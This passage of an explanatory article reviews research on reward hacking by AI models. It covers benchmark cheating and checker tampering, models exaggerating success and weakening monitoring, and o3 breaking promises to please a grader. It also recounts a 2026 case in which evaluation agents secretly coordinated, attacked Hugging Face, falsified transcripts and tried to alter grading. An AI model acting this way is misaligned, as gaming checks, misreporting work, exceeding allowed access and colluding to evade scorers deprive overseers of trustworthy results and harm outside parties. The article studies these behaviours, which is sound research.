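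Cheating was much more common a year later. MIRI reproduces a test that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in June 2025. A model reward hacked in 80% of its attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking it to use only methods the designer had probably intended raised the rate to 95%. MIRI also quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One model considered making a checking function always report success, which would be reward function tampering. Another planned to skip the work in a case where the tests would not detect it, which is gaming.

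Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks where they could take shortcuts by gaming the task, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data, or by tampering with functions used in the evaluation. In 72% of the episodes with reward hacking, the model gave an explicit reason for the shortcut, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. The overall rate of reward hacking combines both kinds of shortcut, so it does not show how often models tampered with the evaluation.

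Some cases are hard to classify. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. According to MIRI, the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. The tests were intact and the code passed them. This is gaming if the tests were meant to measure the model's skill, but a customer who only wanted working code might have no complaint.

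The boundary also becomes unclear when a model marks its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that such a model has potential control over its reward signal. A model that gives itself too high a mark hasn't changed any program or hidden anything from the grader. But the model is part of the implemented reward function, so deliberately inflating the mark is improper influence on that function's output. This differs from ordinary gaming, even though the model produces the mark in the same way as the rest of its text.

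Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to MIRI's summary of the study. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learns to hack as a way of following instructions instead of defying them. The scoring program and the rewards are the same with or without this instruction, so one could not predict the difference from a diagram of the objective alone.

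### Agents that studied their scorer

The most elaborate case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity. Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

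Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce valid flags without completing the tasks, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flags. They then spent days looking for ways to get past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

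| What the agents did or tried to do | Classification | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Produce flags without doing the task | Gaming | None |
| Replace the target software with an easier version | Observation tampering | It is gaming if the target counts only as part of the task |
| Falsify their transcripts | Attempted observation tampering | The scorer did not read the transcripts |
| Alter the grading process | Attempted reward function tampering | METR saw no general method succeed by July 13 |
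| Attack Hugging Face for information about the scorer | Neither by itself | The information could have helped with any of the others |

The transcripts show why it matters whose causal model a diagram represents. In the true diagram, no arrow led from an agent's transcript to its score, so there was no instrumental control incentive on the transcript. The agents' own model included that arrow, so they could intend to influence the score through the transcript. A designer who checked the true diagram would have correctly ruled out the incentive but would not have predicted what the agents did.

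At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in altering them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results, all of which seemed to be small tests. These figures are approximate because METR relied on AI models to read most of the material. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they always gave the aim as fooling the automated scorer, not people.

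Pursuit of the score does not fully explain the agents' behavior. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Many of these agents thought they had already lost, so they risked little, but an agent that cares only about its own score would still have no reason to run the experiments. METR says that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

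Training may have encouraged this cooperation. MIRI reports that, while still in training, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for over two months to exchange messages. If working together raised their scores, training would have reinforced it.

The agents may have gone further after July 13, the end of the period METR examined. OpenAI reports that they later compromised more of its infrastructure, and METR cannot rule out that they then managed to erase parts of their transcripts. Erasing them would not have raised the agents' scores, because the scorer did not read the transcripts.

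Cheating also spread from agent to agent. Some agents developed ways to falsify transcripts and shared them with the rest, and others soon tried them. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined it. METR found that they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, so they were not simply copying each other.

### Habit or pursuit of the score?

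Opportunity and difficulty help explain when models cheat. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to hack when given harder versions, and many of OpenAI's agents cheated when they could not do their tasks. But the difficulty does not explain why the agents cheated instead of reporting that they had failed.

Some unwanted behaviour is clearly just habit. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit. This was gaming in the wide sense, because the reward model overrated answers that mentioned goblins, but a model could pick up the habit without reasoning about its score, as Turner's account would predict.

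Habit may also explain cheating in ordinary use, where models often have no score to gain. MIRI describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

To find out whether a model is pursuing its score, researchers need to change what earns a high score and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Announcing the change in a prompt is unreliable, because the model may recognise the test and respond with whatever it thinks the researchers want. Promising rewards is not enough either. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that incentive wording in prompts had no detectable effect on how often two models completed their tasks, but the result would be the same if the models were already doing their best.

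Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents such as articles and memos. In one experiment, a copy of a model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish its task.

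The tests used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a period of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely, even when it believed that the company's leadership wanted the opposite. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would not produce this difference. The experiment resembles changing a mechanism node in *Discovering Agents*, but it changes the model's belief about the scoring rule rather than the rule itself, so the researchers do not have to retrain the model under a new reward each time.

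Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model responded most strongly to the party it had learned to please. They also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat changed much less.

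This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can produce a model that pursues its score. Turner had thought the score unlikely to become a trained agent's main aim. But the evidence comes from coding tasks and models without safety training, and it does not show that these models would tamper. A model that breaks a promise because it expects the grader to approve is doing what the grader rewards, without changing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that a model can reward hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, and that a reward-seeking model can behave well.

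Experiments on models' internal representations support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of a grader during training, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, so that representation had been helping it to score well.

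The evidence suggests that much everyday cheating is a learned habit, while some models also adjust their behaviour to what they think will score well. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation seem to have done both. They investigated the scorer in detail and adapted their plans to what they believed about it, but they also helped each other to their own disadvantage.

None of this shows that a model values a high score for its own sake. It might want the score because a low one could lead its developers to change it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* does not try to separate these motives, which can lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. Some observers dismissed o3's behaviour as a simple wish for reward on the current task, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes a personal comment replying that "we can't tell what it is". The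 difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because a model that wanted a high score only to protect another goal would then have no reason to keep seeking one.
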